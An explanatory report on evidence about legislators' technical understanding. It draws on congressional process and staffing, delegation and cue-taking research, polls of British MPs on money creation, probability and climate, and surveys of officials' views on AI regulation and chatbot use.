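# What surveys and hearings show about legislators' understanding of the technologies they regulate

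## How legislators learn about technical subjects, and how their understanding can be measured

Legislators write rules for banks, internet companies, encrypted messaging and artificial intelligence (AI), and few of them have any training in these subjects. There are several kinds of evidence about how well they understand what they regulate. Pollsters and academics have asked them factual questions and had them rate their own knowledge. Political scientists have studied hearing transcripts and voting records, and have run experiments in which only some members receive a briefing. The histories of particular laws sometimes show what the drafters believed about a technology and where they were wrong. A low score on any one of these measures does not settle how competent a legislature is, because a legislature can use knowledge that most of its members lack.

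### Where facts enter a bill

The Congressional Research Service is a support agency, a non-partisan body inside a legislature that supplies research. Its *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes the usual route of a bill. A member and the member's staff work out a proposal, and attorneys in the chamber's Legislative Counsel office help them put it into legal language. The bill then goes to the committee that covers its subject. The committee's chair picks the few bills that will get serious attention. The committee may hold a hearing, where agencies, companies and interest groups give short oral statements and submit longer written ones, and members take turns asking questions. Members vote on changes to the text at a later meeting called the markup.

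After that, there are fewer chances to fix a technical mistake. To pass most of the bills it takes up, the House uses a procedure that limits debate to 40 minutes and allows no floor amendments. A bill can also reach the floor without a hearing.

Much of the learning happens outside these formal steps. In *Expertise Acquisition in Congress*, Fong, Lowande and Rauh (2023) attribute most of Congress's expertise to its staff, for whom it requires no formal training. Congress loses that expertise quickly. When a member loses or retires, only 30 per cent of the office's staff still work in Congress at the end of the following year, compared with 68 per cent when the member wins. They also found that aides were less willing to attend training in overseeing government agencies when their member was about to leave, since the skill has little value in other jobs.

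The total number of House staff barely changed between 1977 and 2023, rising from 8,831 to 9,247, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023* (2023). But over that period, staff working for members shifted from committees, which specialise, to members' personal offices, which have to cover every subject.

An aide who doesn't understand a technical subject can ask a support agency such as the Congressional Research Service. According to the Committee on House Administration's *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service*, the service's director, Karen Donfried, told a House committee that its answers are non-partisan, authoritative, on time and confidential. Confidentiality lets members ask elementary questions without rivals finding out, but it also prevents researchers from seeing those questions,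 which would be excellent evidence of what members don't know. Congress once had a similar agency specifically for technology, the Office of Technology Assessment, but stopped funding it in 1995.

Lobbyists supply some of the technical knowledge that legislators lack, and they know their industries well. Regulators also supply facts, and they often settle the details, since a statute may state an aim and leave an agency to write the technical standard. *Hearings on the Hill*, a study of congressional witnesses by Ban, Park and You, treats the agencies as better informed than the committees that oversee them. Delegating the details only postpones legislators' need for knowledge, because a committee must later judge whether the agency did what the law intended.

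### Three senses of understanding

Christian Fong, a political scientist who has worked as a Senate aide, said in an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022) that ordinary members have to vote on subjects they know little about. Knowing their own state and holding firm economic views may give them little guidance on, for example, a bill to reduce driftnet bycatch, the dolphins and other animals that fishing boats catch by accident.

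"Understanding" that bill could mean knowing how the technology works, such as how a driftnet hangs in the water and why dolphins swim into it. It could mean knowing what the proposed rule would do, including whether boats would switch to other gear, what the switch would cost and how many dolphins would survive. Or it could mean knowing whom to ask and how far to trust the answer. People can have one of these kinds of understanding without the others. A marine engineer may know nets well but badly misjudge how fishing companies would respond to a ban, while a member who has never seen a net may know whom to ask after sitting for ten years beside a colleague on the fisheries committee.

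### The case for delegation

On one view, legislators need only the last two, a grasp of what a rule would do and good sources. This view rests partly on how legislatures organise themselves. *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees* (Gilligan and Krehbiel, 1987) presents a mathematical model of a chamber and one of its committees. Both know which outcomes they want, but neither is certain which outcome a given policy will produce. The committee can find out with some effort. The chamber can see whether the committee has done this work, but not what the committee learned.

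If the chamber may freely amend a committee's proposal, a committee whose aims differ from the chamber's has a reason to make the proposal vague, so that the chamber cannot work out exactly what the committee knows and rewrite the bill to suit itself. The chamber then decides under uncertainty, and the committee gains so little from studying the matter that it frequently does not study it at all. Under a closed rule, the chamber commits in advance to either accept the committee's bill unchanged or keep the existing law. This gives the committee more influence, and so more reason to study. The chamber gets a better-informed bill that leans somewhat towards the committee's wishes, and over a wide range of conditions the chamber is better off than if it could amend the bill. Krehbiel, in *Information and Legislative Organization*, developed this into a general theory, against the common view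 that Congress organises itself mainly so that members can trade votes.

Members outside the committee can also copy the votes of colleagues who know more, a habit that political scientists call cue-taking. Members described doing this in interviews in the 1970s, but matching votes are weak evidence of it, because friends in a legislature tend to agree anyway. Fong, in *Expertise, Networks, and Interpersonal Influence in Congress* (2020), addressed this problem by studying members who joined a committee mid-session between 1979 and 2015 because the seat's previous holder had died, resigned or moved. No election had just changed the chamber's membership, so the main change was in what the new committee member knew. Fong then compared how often frequent cosponsors of that member's bills voted with the member on the committee's subjects before and after the member joined.

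They agreed on about four more votes a session afterwards, when such pairs already voted together 73 per cent of the time. Adding up the influence of all committee members, Fong estimates that cue-taking accounts for between 5.4 and 31.5 per cent of voting decisions, and finds that it crosses party lines. The range is wide, and Fong assumes that members learn something from serving on a committee, which is likely but was not measured. The estimate is also based only on agreement, so it would be the same if the new expert was wrong and colleagues followed anyway.

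In *Is Position-Taking Contagious?*, Zelizer ran two field experiments in a state legislature and found that cues influence a large share of members' positions. Zelizer told the Niskanen Center that the effects would probably be much smaller on prominent, bitterly contested issues, where members already have more information and face more pressure.

### The reply: experts disagree

Gilligan and Krehbiel's result holds only while the committee and the chamber want roughly similar things and learning the subject does not take too much effort. If their aims differ enough, the chamber has good reason to distrust the committee's proposals. Some evidence suggests that the House behaves accordingly. *Testing an Informational Theory of Legislation* (2012), an analysis of House votes, reports that the more biased a bill's sponsor is, in either direction, the less often the House takes up the bill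 under a closed rule.

Knowing an expert's leanings takes skill but no knowledge of engineering. It does not help when two experts with similar aims contradict each other on a point of fact. A member who wants to save dolphins may hear from one trusted biologist that acoustic alarms on nets work and from another that they do not. The member then needs enough knowledge of the first kind to see why they disagree and to ask a question that would show which one is right. Such disputes are common, and the people who supply information are seldom neutral. Ban and colleagues describe groups competing to inform Congress in order to influence it, and committees choosing witnesses partly for political ends. Party leaders also have their own reasons to withhold information. In the same podcast, Zelizer cited the political scientist Jim Curry's argument that leaders deliberately keep ordinary members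 uninformed so that guidance from the top has more influence.

Delegation also depends on someone in the chain understanding the subject. Committees that handle fisheries or farm subsidies have had decades to gather such people. When a technology is new, legislators may have no informed colleague to follow, and the first outsider to explain it to them may be the company that sells it.

A weaker version of the delegation argument therefore holds. Most members can do without technical knowledge on most bills, provided that some members and aides have it and the rest can recognise when their sources conflict. So a chamber's average score for technical understanding is a poor guide to the quality of its laws. The scores of the relevant committee and its staff would be a better guide, but pollsters rarely interview enough of either to report them.

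### What a survey of legislators can measure

Surveys measure understanding through knowledge tests and self-assessments. A knowledge test asks legislators or their staff questions that have right answers. A self-assessment asks respondents to rate their own understanding of a subject, so it measures confidence as much as knowledge. Knowledge tests mostly measure understanding in the first sense, and sometimes in the second. Neither format shows much about whether a member knows whom to ask.

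Surveys of legislators normally have samples of 50 to 100, because legislators are few and busy. For Ipsos' *Priorities for economic growth among MPs and the public* (2025), interviewers contacted 577 members of the British House of Commons and spoke to 140, about one in four. They asked most questions of only some of those 140. A decade earlier the same firm, then called Ipsos MORI, contacted 343 MPs and interviewed 103.

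Pollsters weight survey answers to correct for imbalances they can observe in a sample. Savanta's *Deliberative Democracy Polling* (2026), conducted for the charity Carnegie UK, surveyed 100 MPs and weighted their answers by party, region, age, length of service and the safety of their seats. Such weighting cannot correct for differences in curiosity or time spent on a subject, which are most likely to matter in a test of knowledge.

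For a random sample, the margin of error gives the range around a survey percentage within which the figure for all members probably lies. The usual formula assumes a very large population. When a survey reaches more than about 5 per cent of the people it describes, as nearly every poll of MPs does, statisticians add a correction, which the textbook publisher OpenStax sets out in *7.4 Finite Population Correction Factor*:

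margin of error = z × √[p(1 − p) / n] × √[(N − n) / (N − 1)]

Here p is the share of respondents who gave a certain answer, written as a decimal, n is the number of respondents, and N is the number of members in the whole legislature. The multiplier z sets the level of confidence; at 1.96, about 95 of every 100 such samples would produce a range that contains the true figure. The last square root is the correction. It falls to zero when everyone answers, since nothing is then left to estimate. The margin is widest when p is 0.5, and these are the results for that case:

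| Respondents | Population | Margin without correction | Margin with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 650 MPs | ±13.9 points | ±13.3 points |
| 100 | 650 MPs | ±9.8 points | ±9.0 points |
| 140 | 650 MPs | ±8.3 points | ±7.3 points |
| 20 | 121 Conservative MPs elected in 2024 | ±21.9 points | ±20.1 points |

A rise from 40 to 50 per cent between two polls of 100 MPs could easily be due to chance. Comparisons between parties are even less reliable, and Ipsos warns readers to treat results from its 20 to 24 interviews with Conservative MPs as indicative only.

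The formula also does not account for the larger risk that those who agree to take part differ from those who refuse. Suppose that 60 per cent of the 140 MPs in the Ipsos survey could answer a technical question, but only 40 per cent of the 437 whom the firm contacted but did not interview could. The figure for the whole group would be 45 per cent, 15 points below the published one and far outside the margin of error. Nobody knows whether any given poll has a gap of that size, and a low response rate does not distort the result if those who refuse resemble those who take part.

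Pollsters publish totals without names, which makes it easier for a member to admit ignorance. But it also prevents anyone from checking whether the members who got a question wrong sat on the relevant committee, or how they voted. If the questionnaire was online, an aide may have filled it in instead of the member.

Who pays for a survey also matters. YouGov charges £975 to put one standard question to 100 MPs in its monthly *UK MPs Omnibus*. A campaign group or training company can easily afford to buy a headline about ignorant politicians this way, and can keep quiet about a result it dislikes. YouGov's *Six tips for writing questions for MPs* (2016) advises that an MP should be unable to tell which side the questioner is on. A sponsored poll can meet that standard and still mislead through its choice of subject, so its exact wording and full tables matter more than the press release.

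### When a misunderstanding shaped a law

Even a perfect survey would show only what members believed. Whether a false belief altered a statute is a question about causes, and an embarrassing remark at a hearing does not answer it. Four conditions together make a reasonable test:

1. Someone who shaped the text held a false belief, and a record from the time documents it.
2. Correct information was available to them then.
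3. The legal text depended on the belief, so that without it the clause would have been different or absent.
4. Ideology, lobbying or deliberate choice does not explain the clause better.

A hypothetical driftnet law requires a wider mesh because its sponsor told the chamber that dolphins can swim through it, when in fact they cannot. The sponsor's speech meets the first condition, but the same remark from a member who had no part in the bill would not. The second condition holds if the fisheries agency had already published trials showing that the wider mesh failed. If no one had run such trials, the legislature knew no less than anyone else, and calling its belief a misunderstanding would be hindsight. The third condition holds if the statute sets the mesh width, but not if it only tells the agency to reduce bycatch, because the agency could then ignore the sponsor's theory.

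The fourth condition is the hardest to meet because legislators seldom write down their motives. Zelizer told the Niskanen Center about a state scholarship that stopped after a set number of course credits. Students training as military officers took extra classes, so they reached the limit before they graduated. A bill to exempt those classes looked like an easy vote but failed. Zelizer attributed the failure to the bill's cost, but an outsider might conclude that members had not understood how the limit worked.

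Lobbying complicates the test in another way, because a lobbyist may be the source of the false belief. If net manufacturers persuaded the sponsor that the wider mesh worked, lobbying and misunderstanding both contributed, and the useful question is whether the sponsor would have dropped the clause on learning the truth. The best available evidence is often what the legislature does after the error becomes public. A quick amendment suggests an honest mistake, but if members learn that the mesh does not work and leave the clause in place for years, they probably had another reason for wanting it.

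## Tests with right answers: banking and probability

Few pollsters have tested legislators' knowledge. The best-known results come from tests of British MPs on where money comes from and on elementary statistics.

### How a bank loan creates money

Suppose a bank lends a customer £10,000 to buy a car. The bank adds £10,000 to the borrower's current account and records that the borrower owes it £10,000. The new deposit is a debt of the bank and the loan is an asset of the same size, so the bank's books balance. The borrower can spend the deposit, and no other customer's account has fallen, so there is now £10,000 more money in the economy.

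When the borrower pays the dealer, the deposit moves to the dealer's account. If that account is at a different bank, the first bank must transfer £10,000 of its reserves, the balances that banks keep at the Bank of England. Total customer deposits stay the same. When the borrower repays the loan, the borrower's deposit and debt shrink together, and the £10,000 the loan created disappears. Banks cannot lend without limit, because they need reserves to settle payments and enough capital, the owners' stake in the bank, to absorb losses.

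The Bank of England described this process in a 2014 article, "Money creation in the modern economy". Positive Money's *Only 1 out of 10 MPs understand that banks create money* (2014) quotes the article's example of a mortgage, in which the bank credits the buyer's account and "at that moment, new money is created". Deposits of this kind make up about 97 per cent of money, and notes and coins make up the rest. In its news release, reproduced in Positive Money's *Bank of England on Money and Money Creation in the Modern Economy* (2014), the Bank acknowledged that this differs from the account in some economics textbooks. In the usual textbook version, a bank collects savings and then lends them. That may explain some wrong answers, although many of the same textbooks also teach that bank lending increases the amount of money.

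### Two polls on money creation

Positive Money is a British group that campaigns to have the Bank of England, rather than commercial banks, create money. It twice commissioned the polling firm Dods to test MPs on how money is created. In July 2014, 100 MPs marked statements as true or false, or answered "don't know". Positive Money's *Poll shows 85% of MPs don't know where money comes from* (2017) reports an online poll that repeated the test with 50 MPs after that year's general election.

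| Statement | Year | Right | Wrong | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the government can create money (false) | 2014 | 20% | 71% | 9% |
| Only the government can create money (false) | 2017 | 23% | 70% | 6% |
| Bank loans create money and repayments destroy it (true) | 2014 | 12% | 64% | 24% |
| Bank loans create money and repayments destroy it (true) | 2017 | 15% | 62% | 23% |

These scores are worse than guessing. In 2014, about 76 MPs chose either "true" or "false" for the statement about loans. Random guessing would have given about 38 right answers, but only 12 MPs were right. Most of the 76 probably held the opposite belief, that banks lend out money that already exists. The MPs who answered "don't know" probably didn't know. *An experiment on the measurement of political knowledge in surveys* found little evidence that people who choose that option are hiding partial knowledge.

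The wording makes the results harder to interpret. The statement about loans joins two claims, one about lending and one about repayment, so an MP who knew that lending creates money but had never thought about repayment had good reason not to answer "true". The statement about the government likewise combines coins and notes, which the state does issue, with "the electronic money in your bank account", which it mostly does not. It also refers to the "authority" to create money, and an MP might reasonably think that banks have this only because the state licenses them. In both years MPs scored eight points lower on the statement about loans, which is consistent with some of them being confused by the repayment claim, but seven in ten were wrong even on the statement about the government.

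Positive Money, the poll's sponsor, had an interest in a low score. When it published the 2014 results, it asked supporters to email their MPs and argued that members who lacked these facts could not prevent another financial crisis. The poll did not test that argument. However, the answers counted as correct match the Bank of England's, so the sponsor mainly influenced the choice of subject and the conclusions drawn.

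The 2017 poll is too small for reliable comparisons between parties. In it, 19 per cent of Conservatives and 5 per cent of Labour MPs were right about loans. If the 50 respondents matched the make-up of the House, those figures represent four or five of about 24 Conservatives and one of about 20 Labour MPs. On the other statement Labour was slightly ahead, by 29 per cent to 25. The 2014 poll, with twice as many respondents, found no significant difference between the parties. MPs' knowledge did not clearly improve between the two polls. The rise from 12 to 15 per cent is far smaller than the margin of error on the 2017 figure, which is nearly 10 points.

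### The coin question

The Royal Statistical Society has twice had pollsters ask British MPs for the probability of getting two heads from two tosses of a coin. The answer is 25 per cent, because two tosses have four equally likely outcomes and only one is two heads.

In late 2011, Ipsos MORI asked 97 MPs the coin question in face-to-face interviews, and 40 per cent got it right. The most common answer, given by 45 per cent, was 50 per cent, the chance of heads on a single toss. According to Ipsos' *Use of data and statistics*, 77 per cent of MPs in the same survey said they were confident dealing with numbers. Even if every MP who lacked confidence got the coin question wrong, 37 per cent of those surveyed would still have been both confident and wrong.

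Savanta ComRes repeated the question online between November 2021 and January 2022. The Royal Statistical Society's *New RSS survey tests statistical skills of MPs* reports that 52 per cent of 101 MPs answered correctly, while 32 per cent wrongly chose 50 per cent as the answer.

MPs did better than the public on both occasions. In a 2010 Ipsos survey of 1,028 people aged 16 to 64, 30 per cent gave the right answer. In December 2021, 25 per cent of the 2,001 adults surveyed by the polling firm Opinium did. A much larger share of MPs than of voters have degrees, so a comparison with graduates would probably show a smaller gap.

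Whether MPs improved over the decade is less clear. With the correction for a population of 650, the standard error of each result, the typical distance between a sample's figure and the true one, works out as follows:

2021–22: √(0.52 × 0.48 / 101) × √(549 / 649) = 0.0457

2011: √(0.40 × 0.60 / 97) × √(553 / 649) = 0.0459

Multiplying the first figure by 1.96 gives a margin of error of about 9 points, so the true share in 2021–22 was probably between 43 and 61 per cent. For the change between the surveys, the two standard errors combine:

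√(0.0457² + 0.0459²) = 0.065

The rise of 12 points is therefore about 1.85 times its standard error of 6.5 points, just short of the conventional 1.96. If nothing had changed, two samples of this size would differ by 12 points or more about six times in a hundred. The 95 per cent range for the change runs from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 25. In *Behind the numbers*, a commentary for the Society, Anthony Masters gives almost the same range and calls an improvement likely, which is a fair reading of the figures.

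But the calculation assumes that the two surveys were equivalent, and they differed in both wording and method. The 2011 interviewers asked about spinning "a coin", while the later questionnaire asked about tossing "a fair coin", which rules out a biased coin. MPs had to answer the interviewers on the spot, but those filling in the later online form could write out the possibilities, look up the answer or ask an aide. Barabas, Jerit and colleagues (2014) note that question format, incentives and survey procedure strongly affect how much people appear to know. The move online probably raised the score, though nobody has measured by how much.

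The people eligible to answer may have changed too. Ipsos MORI weighted its results to reflect the balance between ministers, opposition spokespeople and other members. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas emissions* (Kenny and Geese, 2025) reports that Savanta does not invite ministers to join its panel of MPs, because they must keep to government policy. If Savanta already excluded ministers in 2021, the later survey left out the people with the most direct power over policy.

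The Oxford blog Practical Ethics reported that 47 per cent of Conservative MPs and 77 per cent of Labour MPs got the 2011 question wrong. The sample had 41 Conservatives and 44 Labour members, so the 30-point gap is about three standard errors and is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Ten years later the parties scored almost the same, with 50 per cent of Conservatives and 53 per cent of Labour MPs answering correctly. Elections had replaced many members in between, so the change doesn't necessarily mean that any individual MP had learned anything.

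The Society also linked correct answers to experience. In the later survey, 68 per cent of MPs first elected between 2001 and 2009 were right, against 38 per cent of those elected in 2019. But the whole sample was only 101 people, and when several small groups are compared, the highest-scoring group's lead is usually partly luck.

### Averages and a virus test

The 2021–22 survey had two further questions. One gave five rolls of a die, 1, 3, 4, 1 and 6, and asked for the mean and the mode. The mean is 3 (the total, 15, divided by the number of rolls, 5), and the mode, or most common value, is 1. MPs had to type their answers, which makes a lucky guess less likely than with a list of options.

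The other question described a virus test that gives a false positive to one in every 1,000 uninfected people. Respondents had to say how likely they were to be infected if they tested positive. The right answer was that there was not enough information to know.

| Question | MPs, 2011 | MPs, 2021–22 | Public, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads from two tosses | 40% | 52% | 25% |
| Mean of five rolls | Not asked | 64% | About 25% |
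| Mode of five rolls | Not asked | 63% | About 25% |
| Meaning of a positive virus test | Not asked | 16% | 15% |

The virus question is hard because the false-positive rate describes only people who are not infected. To interpret a positive result, one also needs to know how common the virus is and how often the test detects it. If 100,000 people take a test that detects 80 per cent of infections, and 1,000 of them have the virus, the test detects 800 of those infections and gives about 99 of the other 99,000 people a false positive. Someone with a positive result then has an 89 per cent chance of being infected. If only 10 people have the virus, the test detects 8 of them but still gives about 100 false positives, and the chance drops to about 7 per cent.

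Respondents could choose from four percentages, "Not enough information to know" and "Don't know". Someone picking at random from these six options would be right about 17 per cent of the time, so the MPs' 16 per cent and the public's 15 per cent are no evidence that anyone in either group knew the answer, though some no doubt did. Masters notes in a companion article on the public survey that sampling error could explain the small difference between the two scores. MPs had done clearly better than the public on coins and averages, but they did not on this question, which was the closest to the pandemic decisions they were then debating.

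### How much depends on the question

Two surveys on climate change show how much a score can depend on which fact the pollster asks about. In September and October 2023, Kenny and Geese had Savanta ask 100 MPs by what year global greenhouse gas emissions must peak to limit warming to 1.5 degrees, according to a 2022 report by the UN's climate science panel. The right answer was 2025, the earliest of six options. Only 14.9 per cent of MPs chose it, as did 14.2 per cent of the British public. Respondents were told to guess if they were unsure, and random guessing would produce 17 per cent, so this result too is compatible with almost nobody knowing the answer.

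MPs' wrong answers differed by party more than random guessing would explain. About 27 per cent of Labour MPs chose 2025, compared with under 9 per cent of Conservatives, and the parties' voters differed in the same direction. Some respondents may have had no memory of the report and based their answers on how urgent they felt the problem was. The correct answer is also less certain than the probability of two heads. Kenny and Geese cite a BBC article whose headline called the UN finding "widely misinterpreted".

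In April 2025, YouGov asked a different climate question to 108 MPs from the Parliament elected the year before. Alasdair Johnstone reports in *Confusion among MPs over net zero* that 66 per cent recognised that stopping climate change requires net zero emissions, meaning that any remaining emissions are balanced by removals, and 10 per cent said the opposite. The two polls cannot show a change over time, because an election had replaced much of the House. But the first poll alone would suggest that MPs knew almost nothing about climate science, even though most would seem reasonably well informed from the second. A single question about banking or probability can mislead in the same way.

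### The internet, encryption and AI

No one seems to have published a test of what the sitting members of any national legislature know about the internet, encryption or AI. Surveys of American state legislators or local officials may contain a few factual questions, but the well-known claims that national legislators are ignorant of these subjects are based on other evidence.

The nearest equivalent is from Zambia, where the National Assembly sent a questionnaire about AI to all its MPs and staff before designing a training course. It found "widespread misconceptions", according to the Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Building AI literacy in parliaments* (2026). The published summary does not specify the misconceptions or separate MPs' answers from those of staff. It reports that 59 per cent of respondents indicated an understanding of ethical considerations and 47 per cent of privacy concerns,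 but these figures appear to be self-reported.

Hopsø and Svanæs's *The Design and Evaluation of a Hands-on AI Literacy Workshop for Politicians* describes a three-hour course developed in Norway and intended eventually for members of parliament. Because MPs are hard to recruit, the researchers tested it on three politicians aged 15 to 17. They had earlier interviewed five other young people, most of whom thought that an AI system built to drive a car would also be good at language. The interviews don't show how many legislators think the same. Older evidence is weaker still. Transblawg's *Politicians and the Internet / Politiker, von Kindern befragt* (2007) describes a German breakfast television item in which children questioned politicians about their computers and got poorly informed answers. Those answers may not be typical, since a television producer has good reason to choose the worst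 ones.

Researchers have repeatedly tested the public's knowledge of technology, so suitable questions for legislators already exist. In a ten-question survey in 2019, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, found that 28 per cent of US adults could identify an example of two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. In the same survey, 24 per cent knew that private browsing hides a person's history only from other users of the same computer. Pew's *Quiz* uses nine questions on AI, cybersecurity and technology companies that Pew put to 5,101 adults in 2023. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of public attitudes to regulation, classed people as having high knowledge of AI if they correctly answered three factual questions. The answers were face recognition, the company Anthropic and deepfakes.

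Pollsters could give any of these tests to legislators, but most of the questions would reveal little about their work. Recognising the name of an AI company mainly shows that someone follows the news, and knowing how to secure an account is a consumer's skill. A more useful test would cover facts on which a proposed rule depends. One such question is whether a company can give the police readable copies of messages protected by end-to-end encryption, where only the sender and the recipient hold the keys. A legislator who wrongly answers yes may vote for a disclosure rule that the company cannot obey.

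### From a general question to a particular bill

The reaction to the 2014 poll on money suggests how much a wrong answer matters. By October, more than 1,800 people had emailed their MPs about it, and Labour members had settled on a standard reply, which the Positive Money campaign published in *What do Labour MPs know about money?* (2014). In it, they called for tight limits on banks' leverage, the amount banks lend relative to their capital. They noted that Labour had proposed amendments to the Banking Reform Bill, including one for a leverage target set by the Treasury, which the government rejected. They also accepted that the campaign's three factual points were "broadly correct".

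A shared reply is poor evidence of what any one MP knew, and a party researcher may well have written it. It does show that members of a party whose MPs had mostly failed the general question could get help from someone who understood the bill. They also didn't need to know that banks create deposits to judge the leverage amendment. If a bank finances £100 of loans with £3 of its owners' money, losses of 4 per cent will make it insolvent, whether the other £97 came from existing savings or from deposits it created.

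For other proposals the missing fact is essential. Positive Money wants to transfer money creation from private banks to the Bank of England, and an MP who believes the state already creates all money cannot see what the plan would change. The virus question is similar. A member who thinks a positive result means near-certain infection would badly misjudge a bill requiring everyone who tests positive to isolate while the virus is rare, because most of those confined would be healthy.

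Practical Ethics drew the broader conclusion from the 2011 coin results that people who reason badly about probability will make worse decisions. That is plausible for decisions they make alone, but MPs rely on other people's calculations for most bills, and the coin question tests only a small part of the skill of checking those calculations.

Knowing the facts may not change how legislators vote, either. Philip Cowley, in *The Professor Will See You Now*, describes a 2023 study by Adam Thal of American politicians' knowledge of economic hardship. Most gave seriously wrong figures, but those who then saw the correct figures expressed the same policy views as those who didn't see them.

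## What legislators and their staff say about their own knowledge

Pollsters have asked some members of national legislatures how well they think they understand AI, but nobody seems to have tested what the members of any national legislature know about it. Self-assessments are easy to run and can cover questions with no agreed answer, such as how AI will affect society.

### British MPs in 2023

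In May 2023, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, YouGov surveyed 108 MPs online for Appraise, a British network for people who work on AI policy. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) reports that 23 per cent felt they understood the implications of AI for citizens and society. The margin of error for a random sample of that size is about 7 points, so the share among all 650 MPs was probably between 16 and 30 per cent. Appraise paraphrases the question and does not break down the other 77 per cent, some of whom may have chosen a middle option or "don't know". The published results therefore don't show how many MPs said they did not understand the implications.

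Most MPs still had an opinion about AI. Carter's *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do — And Not Do?* describes a later release of what appears to be the same poll, in which 44 per cent of MPs felt more optimistic than pessimistic about AI, 27 per cent felt the opposite and 29 per cent were unsure. So 71 per cent took a side, and at least 48 per cent of MPs must have done so without feeling that they understood the implications. They may have had good reasons, since an MP can adopt the view of a party spokesperson or a trusted colleague.

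The release also suggests that "don't know" answers are a poor measure of unfamiliarity with a technology. When asked whether they were comfortable with AI filtering email for spam or fraud, 26 per cent of MPs answered "neither" or "don't know", compared with 23 per cent for AI-generated content. Yet spam filters had been sorting people's email for two decades by then, while convincing machine-written text was new.

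The poll's most worrying result, as reported by Verdict, is that 69 per cent of MPs lacked confidence in the expertise of the regulators responsible for AI. Only 7 per cent of Conservative and 6 per cent of Labour MPs thought these regulators had the skills. That spring the British government had published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators instead of creating a new one. Legislators can do without technical knowledge if they delegate to a body that has it, but most of these MPs doubted that such a body existed. Their doubt may be poorly informed, because judging a regulator's expertise in AI takes some knowledge of AI.

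Appraise does not seem to have repeated the survey. The general election of July 2024 replaced much of the House, so the 23 per cent figure describes a Parliament that no longer sits. The closest later poll is YouGov's *Civic Future MP polling* (2025), which surveyed 108 members of the new House in January 2025. Fewer than a third thought that newly elected MPs receive enough training and preparation for the job. The question was about the job as a whole, so an MP could consider the training inadequate without feeling ignorant about technology.

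### American local and state politicians

A much larger survey asked American local politicians whether they knew enough about AI to make decisions. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), the non-profit CivicPulse drew random samples of elected officials in counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. In spring 2022, 524 of them completed the questionnaire, and a different 504 did so a year later. None were state or federal legislators, who Hatz and colleagues warn might not answer the same way.

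Respondents rated their agreement that, if they currently had to make decisions about AI in their position, they would "feel adequately informed to do so". Across both years, 30 per cent agreed and 52 per cent disagreed (54 per cent elsewhere in the paper). "Don't know" was not an option, so the rest chose the neutral answer. With 1,028 respondents, the margin of error is about 3 points.

ChatGPT came out between the two survey waves. Hatz and colleagues conclude that the surge of attention to AI had not yet made local officials more confident or better prepared. They did not include this question in their regressions testing for changes between the years, so a small rise or fall remains possible. Although officials on the whole did not feel ready to decide on AI regulation, the share who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose over the same period from 56 to 74 per cent, and among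 Republicans from 43 to 68 per cent.

Some of these officials had little reason to learn about AI. In the same survey, 57 per cent thought it unlikely that their local government would have to make decisions about AI in the next few years. A township official who expects to vote on road repairs and sewers can reasonably leave AI for later and truthfully report a lack of information. The 52 per cent therefore includes people who sensibly had not tried to follow the subject, as well as those who had tried and failed.

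State legislators do pass AI laws, but there is less evidence about them. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 and received responses from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of just under 2 per cent. The respondents resembled state legislators as a whole in sex, chamber and length of service, though 65 per cent were Republicans, compared with 54 per cent overall. The comparison did not cover interest in AI, which was probably higher among the respondents because they chose to answer an unsolicited questionnaire about AI policy, sent almost a year before ChatGPT made the subject famous.

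The questionnaire defined AI for legislators and asked about their knowledge of it. It also asked them to rank seven kinds of source, including companies, academics, the public and the federal government, by how important it was to listen to them. Republicans ranked private companies a full standard deviation higher than Democrats did, which is a large gap. Democrats gave more weight to the federal government and to international bodies. On specific topics, the parties agreed about academics and think tanks, ranking them second on average for ethical and social issues and third for security and economic competitiveness.

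This ranking of academics above lobbyists is rare evidence on the third sense of understanding, knowing whom to ask, but it is only a stated preference. In a real debate, the lobbyist may be the one who turns up. Other answers show how readily people agree with uncontroversial statements. For example, 96 per cent supported the careful management of AI, which hardly anyone would oppose, whatever they knew about it.

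### Polls about using AI and regulating it

Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* reports an anonymous poll from 2 March 2026, which 40 of the 132 members of Ohio's legislature answered. Most of the 40 said they used AI in their legislative work and that it made them more efficient. The poll's six AI questions covered use and policy, not how well members understood the technology.

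Axios describes the members as confused and indecisive, based largely on the 38 per cent who were undecided about whether government should use AI more and the 39 per cent who were undecided about whether students should use it for schoolwork. Each figure represents about 15 people. Being undecided also doesn't show that a member is uninformed, since someone who had read the research on AI in schools might find it inconclusive, and someone who had read none of it might still answer at once.

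The published percentages on who should regulate AI are consistent with a group of 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans. By that count, eleven Democrats wanted federal regulation and one wanted the states to do it. Seven Republicans chose federal regulation, ten chose the states, and two wanted no regulation. Nine of the 40 members were undecided. More members had an opinion on this question, on which national politicians had already taken sides, than on AI in schools or government offices, which they could observe for themselves. Party cues may explain the difference, but the poll is too small to establish that.

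The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that members of Congress and their aides were using chatbots to write speeches, sort constituents' letters, prepare questions for hearings and draft amendments. Both chambers allow this for official work. Representative Anna Paulina Luna said she preferred the chatbot Grok while her aide preferred Claude.

Regular use can teach an aide that chatbots sometimes invent sources, but it teaches much less about how companies train a model, how they test it for dangerous abilities or what a legal duty to test would involve. Users may not even know the rules for their own use. The Inter-Parliamentary Union describes a 2025 survey at the French National Assembly in which 41 per cent of administrative staff used AI tools, and most of those used ChatGPT every week. Many wanted guidance on what they could do with the tools, especially which data they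 could enter. The Assembly responded with a charter that restricts cloud-based AI tools to public information.

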